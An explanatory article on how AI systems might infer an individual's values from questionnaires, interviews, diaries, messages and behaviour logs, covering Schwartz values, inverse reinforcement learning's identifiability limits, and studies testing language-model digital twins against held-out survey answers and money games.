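# Which personal records let an AI infer one person's values

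## Values, preferences and the records a person leaves

Value inference is the attempt to work out what one person cares about from evidence such as survey answers, interviews, diaries, messages, logs of clicks and purchases, or the reports of friends and relatives. Psychologists have studied personal values since at least the 1930s, mostly with questionnaires. A language model can now read years of someone's messages in minutes and write a fluent account of what matters to that person. Checking such an account is hard and requires a few concepts from psychology and statistics.

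Inferring one person's values also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want. Developers commonly tune language models on human feedback, by having people compare answers and training the model towards the ones they favour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this aims at average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences between people. Tuning to a group, such as a country or an age band, repeats the problem on a smaller scale, since the members of a group disagree too. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, propose modelling each person directly, without sorting people into groups first. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026)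 argues that existing methods for individuals often pick up passing preferences or copy a writing style, and miss the stable values behind a person's reasoning. That matters more once an assistant acts for someone, because an assistant that gets the person's tone right but their priorities wrong will write convincing emails that the person would never have sent.

### Value, preference, attitude, trait

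Ana takes the night train to Paris when she could have flown. Her *preference* for the train is a ranking of one option over another in a given choice. Her support for a tax on jet fuel is an *attitude*, a judgment for or against a specific thing. Her frequent worrying reflects a *trait*, a stable tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, whether or not she cares about having it. Protecting the natural environment matters to her at home, at work and when she votes. This is a *value*, a lasting judgment that something matters, which guides a person's choices across many situations.

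Suppose a model predicts, correctly, that Ana will take the train again next month. The prediction gets her preference right and leaves the value open, because the same ticket would suit someone who is scared of flying, or someone who just sleeps well on trains. The difference comes out when circumstances change. Offer a plane that emits nothing, and the environmentalist may well fly, while the nervous passenger stays on the rails. (There is a mathematical proof that behaviour alone, without further assumptions, cannot settle what a person values.)

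Opinions have the same weakness. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2003) calls it hazardous to infer someone's values from their answers to specific opinion questions, because several values can lie behind one opinion. For example, a well-known survey measure asks people to choose among goals for their country, one of which is to give people more say in government decisions. In nine of eleven samples, people who chose that goal tended to value independence and tolerance over power and security. In Israel, it appealed most to people who put conformity, security and tradition first, perhaps because the government of the day was pursuing policies that conservative groups hated. Researchers can still try to infer values from opinions, but they need to ask many questions about many parts of life, and they may not find a consistent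 pattern.

Traits also differ from values in how they relate to behavior. People are called creative because they do creative things, but someone can value creativity for a lifetime and never act on it. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2015) gives this example and measures how much traits and values overlap, using the standard list of each.

### The Schwartz values and the Big Five

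The standard list of values comes from Schwartz. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life, and he derives ten of them from the needs of the body, social interaction and group survival. The statements on the right come from the newest version of his questionnaire, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. Each one completes the phrase "It is important to this person…".

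| Value | What the person wants | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | to develop their own opinions |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | to have all sorts of new experiences |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | to enjoy life's pleasures |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | to be very successful |
| Power | Control over people and resources | to be wealthy |
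| Security | Safety and stability, for self and society | to be personally safe and secure |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | never to violate rules or regulations |
| Tradition | Keeping up cultural and religious customs | to follow traditions |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | to help the people close to them |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | to protect the natural environment |

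The order of the ten values matters because they form a circle, with universalism at the bottom of the list next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing one's own success, for example, tends to leave less room for helping others. Going to church might serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. On this theory, the trade-off among all seven guides the churchgoer. Later work divided the circle into nineteen values, and Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the number of divisions as a matter of convenience.

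Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how much each person is like them, in six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The indirect format means that nobody needs an abstract theory of their own values; they only have to recognise themselves. Scoring then takes three steps:

1. Turn each mark into a number, here 6 for the closest likeness and 1 for none. (Published data may run the other way. In the coding that GESIS, a German social science institute, documents, 1 is the closest likeness.)
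2. Average the items that belong to each value.
3. Subtract the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire.

The last step, subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, is easy to skip but changes the answer. One respondent rates security 5 and averages 5.4 over all items, while another rates it 4 and averages 3.2. On raw scores, the first cares more about security. After the subtraction, the scores are −0.4 and +0.8, so security is a low priority for the first person and a high one for the second. Schwartz holds that relative importance is what should be measured, because people act on trade-offs.

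These scores are themselves rough. A common check is alpha, which is near 1 when the items for one value agree closely with each other. By Schwartz's figures, it averages 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-item version and 0.77 in the 57-item version. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the 57-item version on 53,472 people and found that it reliably measured 15 of the 19 narrower values in the vast majority of groups. So when an AI's inference disagrees with a questionnaire score, some of the error may be in the questionnaire. Values are also lasting only within limits. When Sommer and colleagues tried out the newest version in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are at present, and the instructions have since included the word "now".

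The standard list of personality traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well statements describe them. *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students* used a short form in which "I worry a lot" is an item for neuroticism and "I am full of energy" is an item for extraversion.

Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies and computed the correlation between each of the Big Five traits and each of ten values. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such link. Only two of the fifty correlations were above 0.5: agreeableness with benevolence at 0.61, and openness with self-direction at 0.52. Neuroticism had no dependable link with any value. Even the 0.61, which was corrected upwards for measurement error, means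 that agreeableness accounts for only about 37% of the differences between people in benevolence (0.61 squared is 0.37). Some of the overlap may also come from the wording of values questionnaires, because older portraits often had a second sentence about habits, such as avoiding anything dangerous, which are closer to traits. So even if a model infers someone's Big Five traits perfectly, it has only weak evidence about their values.

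### Who made the record, and what for

Records differ in who produced them and why, and this affects what they leave out.

Researchers write *questionnaires* to compare many people on the same items, and respondents write their answers for strangers. In an *interview*, the person talks to a listener who steers the conversation, usually to get an account of a life or a problem in the person's own words. Both are *self-report*, meaning what people say about themselves, and in both people can make themselves look better than they are.

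People write *diaries* for themselves, to remember or to sort something out. They write *messages* for a particular reader, usually to get something done or to keep in touch. Ana's messages to her landlord are about the boiler, so the fact that they don't mention the environment is no evidence that she doesn't care about it. Conversations with a chatbot are also messages, but their reader is a machine whose replies shape what the person writes next.

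*Behaviour logs* differ from the other records because the person doesn't write them. Software on a phone, a website or a payment system produces them for the company that runs it, which uses them to bill, advertise or recommend videos. The person may not know that the log exists, so they are less likely to pose, but the log also leaves out their reasons for what they did.

An *informant* is someone who knows the person and reports on them, such as a sister, an old friend or a carer. Informants mostly do this because a researcher or clinician asks, or because somebody has to make a decision for a person who can't. *Answers to directed questions* are replies to a human or machine that picks each question for this one person to settle something still in doubt, whereas a questionnaire has the same items for everybody. For example, the questioner might ask Ana whether she would take the clean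 plane.

### Three ways for an AI to use a record

The oldest method is a statistical model trained on many people. A researcher collects, say, the browsing histories of ten thousand people who have also filled in a values questionnaire, and fits a formula that predicts the score from the history. From Ana's history alone, the formula then gives roughly the average score of people with similar histories. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple, related method that finds the people who share the most survey answers with the target person and predicts whatever answer most of them gave to the next question.

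A language model can also read the record and score it directly. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted with a chatbot over a month, and a language model then predicted from the chat logs how each would fill in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. This method doesn't require collecting ten thousand other people's scores first. However, the predictions reflect assumptions about people that the model learned in training, and in this study they were too high on self-direction and too low on tradition.

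A *digital twin* is a language model given one person's records and told to answer as that person would. In a typical set-up, used in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), each prompt contains a text about the person, one question with its response options, and instructions on the format of the answer. A standing instruction tells the model to rely strictly on the text about the person. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), that text comes from a long-running survey panel. Some versions contain only background facts such as age, and others add the person's earlier answers to similar questions. If Ana's twin answers a question about pension reform exactly as she did, it has reproduced her attitude, but somebody still has to infer her values from that answer.

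### Checking a prediction

The basic test compares the model's prediction with a *held-out answer*, which is an answer the person gave but the tester kept from the model. The panel study holds out answers by date. Its personas draw on survey answers from before 2023 and predict later ones.

In a toy example, four people rate from 1 to 6 how much they are like someone who finds it important to follow traditions.

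| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Same question two weeks later | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model's prediction | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Most common answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model matches two answers out of four, or 50%. This is better than it sounds, because only three of the four people repeated their own answer (second row). *Retest agreement*, how often people give the same answer when asked again, is therefore 75%, and it would be odd to demand much more than that of a model. Some researchers divide the model's score by retest agreement and would report 67% here. Retest agreement also depends on how much time passes before people are asked again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses one survey with a gap of ten days and another with a gap of two years. Over two years some people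 will really have changed their minds, so low agreement reflects change as well as carelessness.

The bottom row is a *baseline*, a simple prediction that a model must beat to show that it has learned something. Giving everybody the most common answer matches two out of four, the same as the model, so exact matches don't show that the model has learned anything. This also happens with real data. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 200 of each person's survey statements, and it got 63% of the held-out choices right, compared with 65% for the majority answer.

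The toy model scores better on correlation. Its predictions rise exactly in step with the four answers, so the correlation is 1, even though the model pulls Ana and Dev towards the middle. Its predictions also separate traditional people from untraditional ones, which the baseline can't do because it gives everyone the same number.

That correlation is calculated across people, on one question. Studies of digital twins also report correlations within one person, across many questions, and high correlations of this kind are much easier to get. Suppose the average answer to a question, its *item mean*, is 5 for helping those close to you, 4 for following traditions and 2 for being wealthy, and that Ana answers 6, 2 and 1. The item means correlate with her answers at 0.87, although they contain no information about her. A twin whose answers also correlate with hers at 0.87 may therefore reflect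 only how people answer on average.

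## Deciding what to infer, and why behaviour alone does not settle it

Ben gets into bed at eleven and scrolls through videos on his phone until he falls asleep at two. He has told his sister that he wants to be asleep by midnight. If he thought it over on a free afternoon, knowing what short nights do to him and how the app picks its videos, he might stand by what he told her, or he might decide that those three hours are the only ones in the day that belong to him.

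An AI trying to learn what Ben wants could target what he does, what he says he wants, or what he would endorse after reflection with good information. Someone has to choose the target first, because an inference can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Three targets

The case for inferring values from behaviour is that choosing usually means giving something up, which talking doesn't require. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*, and the method works well when people know their options. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer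 the preferences of irrational agents* that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

When an AI relies on what people say about their values, people can give reasons and discuss choices they have never had to make. They also stay in charge of describing their own lives. But their descriptions are unstable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

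What someone would endorse after reflection is the most attractive target, since it leaves out slips, ignorance and remarks made to please a sister. But nobody can observe it directly, and the result may depend on who leads the reflection. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. Using this target also risks paternalism, because anyone who wants to overrule Ben can claim that a wiser Ben would agree.

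For a map app, predicting what people do is often enough. For values, reflective endorsement is the closest of the three, and actions and statements are evidence about it. (How to test for it is a later topic.)

### Are preferences the wrong thing to look for?

People often describe all three targets as preferences, such as Ben ranking scrolling above sleeping or the other way round. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a ranking doesn't adequately represent what a person values because it leaves out why one option is better. Without the reasons, a model can't tell how the person would judge something new. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options under each concept separately,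 weighs the results against each other as far as that is possible, and then decides.

A person may not be able to weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them. They still have to live somewhere, so the record will show a choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes research suggesting that people in such cases narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then pick among these by some secondary criterion, often partly at random. A model given only the final choice will treat the tie-break as a preference.

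Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, rather than simply maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences. This mainly changes what the assistant may do with an inference about its user's values. It still needs to make inferences, because they say that helping someone involves estimating that person's goals. Their objection is useful for making that estimate because it suggests looking for the person's reasons as well as how they rank their options.

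### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the main technical method for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function.

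Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified a key difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because then no behaviour is better than any other. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb for getting a single answer, but the behaviour gives no reason to think that answer is the true one.

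More plausible rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose Chloe attends an evening course, gets a diploma at the end, and values staying at home at 0.

| | Attending | Having the diploma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe wants the diploma | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe enjoys the classes | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Chloe might attend college because she wants a diploma or because she enjoys the classes. If the college stopped awarding diplomas, she would keep attending only if she enjoyed the classes.

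There is a general recipe for building such rivals. Take any function *h* that gives a number to each situation, and turn the reward *r* into

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

*s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, and β is how much weight the person gives the next step relative to this one. The new reward leads to exactly the same behaviour, because whatever *h* adds when the person enters a situation is subtracted when they leave. (In the table, *h* is 3 for having finished the course and 0 otherwise, and β is 1.) Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that anyone can write down without thinking about the person, which scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This function fits the person's behaviour perfectly but can still give wrong predictions once circumstances change.

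Changed circumstances can also help. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing someone in two environments that are different enough can determine their reward function, up to a constant that makes no difference. Comparing what Chloe does before and after the college drops its diplomas is an experiment of this sort. However, the proof assumes we know how the person makes decisions, namely that they pursue their reward well apart from a specified kind of randomness.

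### When the person may be irrational

Ben may not pursue his reward well. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this by splitting behaviour into two unknowns:

policy = planner(reward)

The *policy* is what the person would do in every situation. The *reward* is what they want. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward into the policy, including haste, forgetfulness and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer, or in new environments, would tell it nothing new.

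For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. This could have serious consequences for an assistant, because whatever it does, its loss under at least one reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

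When too many explanations fit, the usual advice is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd pairs of planner and reward are very simple.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Carries out the policy whatever the reward is |
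| 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |

Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair is only a few lines of code longer than the policy. Another pair reverses the signs of both the true reward and the true planner. It describes someone who wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it exactly backwards, and it is about as simple as the true pair.

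Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than this, because it has to separate mistakes from wishes and include the size of each mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

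This step is the weakest in the argument and is presented as a conjecture. Perhaps the shortest program that generates Ben's behaviour contains his goals and his habits as separate parts, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements might contain laws of motion and starting positions. In that case simplicity would favour a sensible account over the absurd ones, but it still wouldn't settle whether that account or its reverse is right, for example whether Ben wants sleep or wants to avoid it. Banning the four bad pairs by hand also helps little, because one can build another by using one absurd pair in half of all situations and a different one in the rest.

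An AI can still predict Ben. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes between treating someone as having preferences to predict what they will do and treating them that way to work out what would satisfy them. A digital twin that matched all of Ben's held-out answers would have learned his policy for answering questions, but every pair above would remain unresolved.

### Ben's phone

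Ordinary pairs cause the same problem as the absurd ones and are harder to dismiss. Suppose that every ten minutes Ben can keep scrolling on his phone or put it down, and he keeps scrolling until he falls asleep. The numbers below are invented and show how much the next ten minutes are worth.

| | What he values | How he decides | Why he scrolls on | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented Ben | Time to himself (3), sleep (2) | Weighs both correctly | 3 beats 2 | Leaving him alone, or a later start at work |
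| Impatient Ben | Time to himself (1), sleep (4) | Counts tomorrow's benefits at a fifth of their worth | 1 beats 0.8 | A lock on the phone at midnight |
| Lonely Ben | Contact with friends (6), sleep (2) | Thinks the app has a 50% chance of bringing contact, when it has almost none | 3 beats 2 | An evening with friends |

All three accounts predict Ben's night equally well. But the lock helps Ben only if he is impatient. If he is contented, it takes away the best part of his day, and if he is lonely, it leaves him just as lonely. A platform that treats watch time as enjoyment in effect assumes he is contented.

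Suppose Ben buys an alarm clock and starts leaving his phone in the kitchen. Most people would take this as good evidence for impatient Ben, but this assumes that his choices at nine in the evening reflect his values better than his choices at midnight. Someone who trusts the midnight choices can reply that at nine Ben was acting the way his sister thinks a sensible adult should. The two sides can agree about everything Ben does and still disagree about which of his actions are mistakes.

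### What can be added to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and lapses, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope a small set will be enough.

One approach is to assume something about how people err. The most common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(k × value), where k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With k at 0, they choose at random. With k at 1, they choose an option that is one point better than the only alternative about 73% of the time. Errors in this model are random, so they tend to cancel out over many choices. But impatient Ben's errors all go the same way, so after a month of his choices, an AI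 using this model will conclude with high confidence that he prefers scrolling to sleep.

Researchers can build particular biases into a model of how a person makes decisions, such as giving too little weight to the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of decision-making led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong one led to smaller errors. They think no realistic model will be completely right, so it matters how much error in the model an inference can tolerate.

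Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the list of biases with one principle, *resource rationality*. It treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. They think it may avoid the problem with simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and were doubtful. The ideas looked extremely difficult to put into practice, and explaining biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The advice to trust slower decisions seems sound, but it is plainly a normative assumption that favours the choices Ben makes on a free afternoon.

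People also get better at things. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero or that the learner's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

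Another option is evidence about how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. For the man with the phone, it would help to know what he was hoping to find each time he opened the app.

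Armstrong has since proposed building a person's values out of such inner evidence. He starts from *partial preferences*, judgments in the person's own mind that compare two situations in one respect and hold the rest fixed. Ben's might include that being rested is better than being tired, and that hearing from friends is better than losing touch. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect these judgments, along with how strongly the person holds each one, by asking short hypothetical questions that don't push them into an unusual state of mind.
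2. Group similar judgments and extend them to situations that the person hasn't considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up according to their strength.
4. Adjust the weights by the person's views about their own preferences, such as Ben's wish to care less about what strangers post.

The result is a single utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the procedure on an invented agent with contradictory preferences, and thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

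The proposal avoids the theorem because it uses what goes on in a person's head as well as what they do. But someone has to recognise these judgments in a brain or in a person's words, and asking about them can create preferences that weren't there before. Extending them to unfamiliar situations may require philosophical work. Adding them up also assumes that they can all be traded against each other, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. Counting these judgments as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption, as Armstrong accepts.

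### A rule for every record

Answering a questionnaire, writing in a diary and sending a message are also things that people do. So the equation applies to them as well:

record = process(values)

The process that produced a record includes whom the person was writing for, what else they could have done, what they had forgotten, and what somebody else wrote for them. Anyone who infers a value from a record assumes something about this process, whether or not they notice, so every record needs a stated assumption about how it was made.

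To infer values from a log of choices, an AI has to make assumptions about the options the person had. If Ana took the night train because the airport was on strike, her ticket is hardly evidence that she cares about the environment. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that getting the options wrong can completely ruin an inference.

Inferring a person's values from a personal archive requires accounting for where each entry came from. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, propose labelling entries as observation, quotation, feeling, interpretation, machine-generated text or declared preference. For example, when a diarist writes warmly about a meal with two missionaries, the entry records a feeling, and an AI shouldn't treat it as a decision to be baptised. The AI also shouldn't count a claim five times because five summaries repeat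 it. They also argue that a longer history, by itself, need not determine which action the person prefers.

An assumption is most useful when it is specific enough to be wrong. "Ben's phone use reflects his preferences" is too vague. "What Ben watches after midnight reflects what he wants at that moment, not what he would choose at noon" is better, because someone can replace it with a rival assumption and see whether the recommendation changes. If it changes, as with the lock, another month of phone logs won't help much, and it would be better to ask Ben about it at noon. Otherwise, there is little need to settle which assumption is right.

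## Using questionnaires and long interviews

In a questionnaire or an interview, people describe themselves on purpose. Inferring values from their answers means assuming that they know what matters to them and are willing to tell a stranger. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from digital twins, because researchers can build a twin from some of a person's answers and test it on the rest.

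### Building a twin

A twin made from a survey is little more than a long prompt. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) built twins of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a European survey on ageing. Each prompt lists about 175 of one person's answers, for example that she is 58, lives in France and "sometimes" feels full of energy. It ends with an instruction to predict her answer to one more question, such as how likely she thinks she is to reach a certain age.

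The general recipe is:

1. Collect the person's answers, or record an interview and transcribe it.
2. Take out the answer to be predicted, along with anything that gives it away.
3. Paste the rest into the prompt, together with the new question and its answer options.
4. Compare the model's pick with the person's own answer.

Nobody has to retrain the model for each person. It simply reads the record again with every batch of questions.

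Interviews take more work because somebody has to conduct them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes software that interviews people by voice. It follows a script of 99 questions from the American Voices Project, a study of American lives, and starts by asking for the person's life story. After each reply, a language model decides whether to follow up or move on. It moves on if someone says they're a dentist, but might ask about particular trails if they mention that they loved nature as a child in New Hampshire. Models get worse at using very long transcripts, so the software works from the latest part of the conversation and short notes it keeps on the person.

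The interviews lasted about two hours. On average, the software asked 82 follow-up questions and participants spoke about 6,500 words. In a pilot of 35 interviews, human interviewers conducted ten and the software conducted the rest. Twins built from the two kinds of transcript predicted survey answers equally well.

The second step of the recipe is the easiest to get wrong. Park and colleagues compared every interview question with every survey question, nearly 55,000 pairs, and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated an interview question. One was whether the person's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up.

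### What an interview adds

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults in the summer of 2024. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of people's circumstances and attitudes, filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. For the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers from different amounts of information.

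| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error, personality (scale 1–5) | Average error, games (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

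(The top row uses the most common answer for the survey and the average for personality and the games.)

On the survey, predictions based on someone's age, gender, race, ideology and party were about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. A short self-description did no better. The interview added about ten points, and the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and the person's own retest agreement. This is real information about individuals. In a further check on 200 participants, twins with both sources matched their own person 73% of the time and a twin with no personal information 64% of the time. Twins with only demographics matched their own person less often (61%) than they matched the twin with no personal information (75%).

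Personality prediction also improved, though less than one might infer from the correlations. The twins with only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone. The correlation is calculated across the five traits within each person, and average scores alone can raise such correlations. With the interview and the survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell about halfway to the retest level.

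The first version of the study, in 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. It came from interview twins that ran on an older model, and it was their accuracy divided by retest agreement. Dividing in this way flatters weak predictions: on the 2026 figures, giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also objected that outsiders couldn't tell how far the transcripts already contained the answers. The screening for duplicates partly meets this objection, but the transcripts remain private, so other researchers still can't check. (Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. The study's design and data collection came first.)

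The team estimates that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference is correct and useful, but it has nothing to do with values. The survey twins could use answers to closely related questions, because the researchers removed only the question being predicted. When a twin predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, its input included that person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. Because a match may come from a fact or a closely related attitude, anyone who wants to infer values needs to check which questions the twin got right.

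The interviews helped most with background, work, religion, class and well-being, and the survey answers helped most with attitudes. Much shorter interviews would be enough for many purposes. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7% accuracy, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it.

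### Choices in games played for money

The games come closest in the study to testing whether stated values guide choices. In one, the participant gets $5 and decides how much to give a stranger. In another, four players get $4 each and choose how much to put in a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to its contributor, so a player who only wants money keeps everything. Two more games test whether participants trust a stranger with money and whether they return money when a stranger trusts them. The last is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. One game, picked at random, set the participants' bonus.

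Adding a two-hour life-story interview and survey answers to the prompt didn't help the twins predict how generous people's choices would be. None of the twins predicted those choices better than the average choice did. Predictions from twins with both the interview and the survey answers correlated significantly less with people's actual choices than predictions from twins with only demographics.

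There are at least three possible reasons, and they have different implications for value inference:

- The model may misuse good evidence. All the twins played too much like someone maximising their earnings, and more information about the person didn't reduce this. Perhaps the transcript does show who is generous, and the model overrides it with its own idea of how to play.
- People's stated values may not carry over to these games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out expressed values without showing how they translate into behaviour under particular incentives. They cite research in which the chance of a good reputation made selfish people more generous by a larger margin than it did generous people. With an audience, the two groups would look more alike.
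- The games may leave little to predict. After training on other participants' choices, a smaller model got the error down to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. People's own retest error was 0.21, so on this measure there was little room for knowledge of the person to show.

The result therefore shows that success on survey questions can't replace a test on choices, but not that people were wrong or lying about their values. If Dev tells the interviewer that he cares about strangers, and his twin answers a survey accordingly, the twin has correctly predicted what Dev says. But a value is supposed to guide choices as well, and we still don't know whether Dev would share the $5. Anyone who infers a value from an interview should name a choice that the value ought to affect, and then check what the person chooses. Park and colleagues propose supplementing the interviews with questions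 about how the person would divide money in hypothetical cases, and with records of what they do on their computer.

### Questions from new studies

Peng and colleagues gave twins a harder test. They started from Twin-2K-500, a data set by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), described in *Database Report*. About 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions on their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background, which took almost two and a half hours in total. In the original tests, the twins did well on held-out answers from the same data set. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part.

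They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. They calculated each correlation across people, separately for each outcome.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
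| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

So the other 500 or so answers did not detectably improve accuracy over demographics alone. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome.

Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 are no closer than predictions of 3 and 3, but they rank the two people correctly. In value inference, the order often matters more than the exact answers, so the improvement in correlation is more interesting than the unchanged accuracy.

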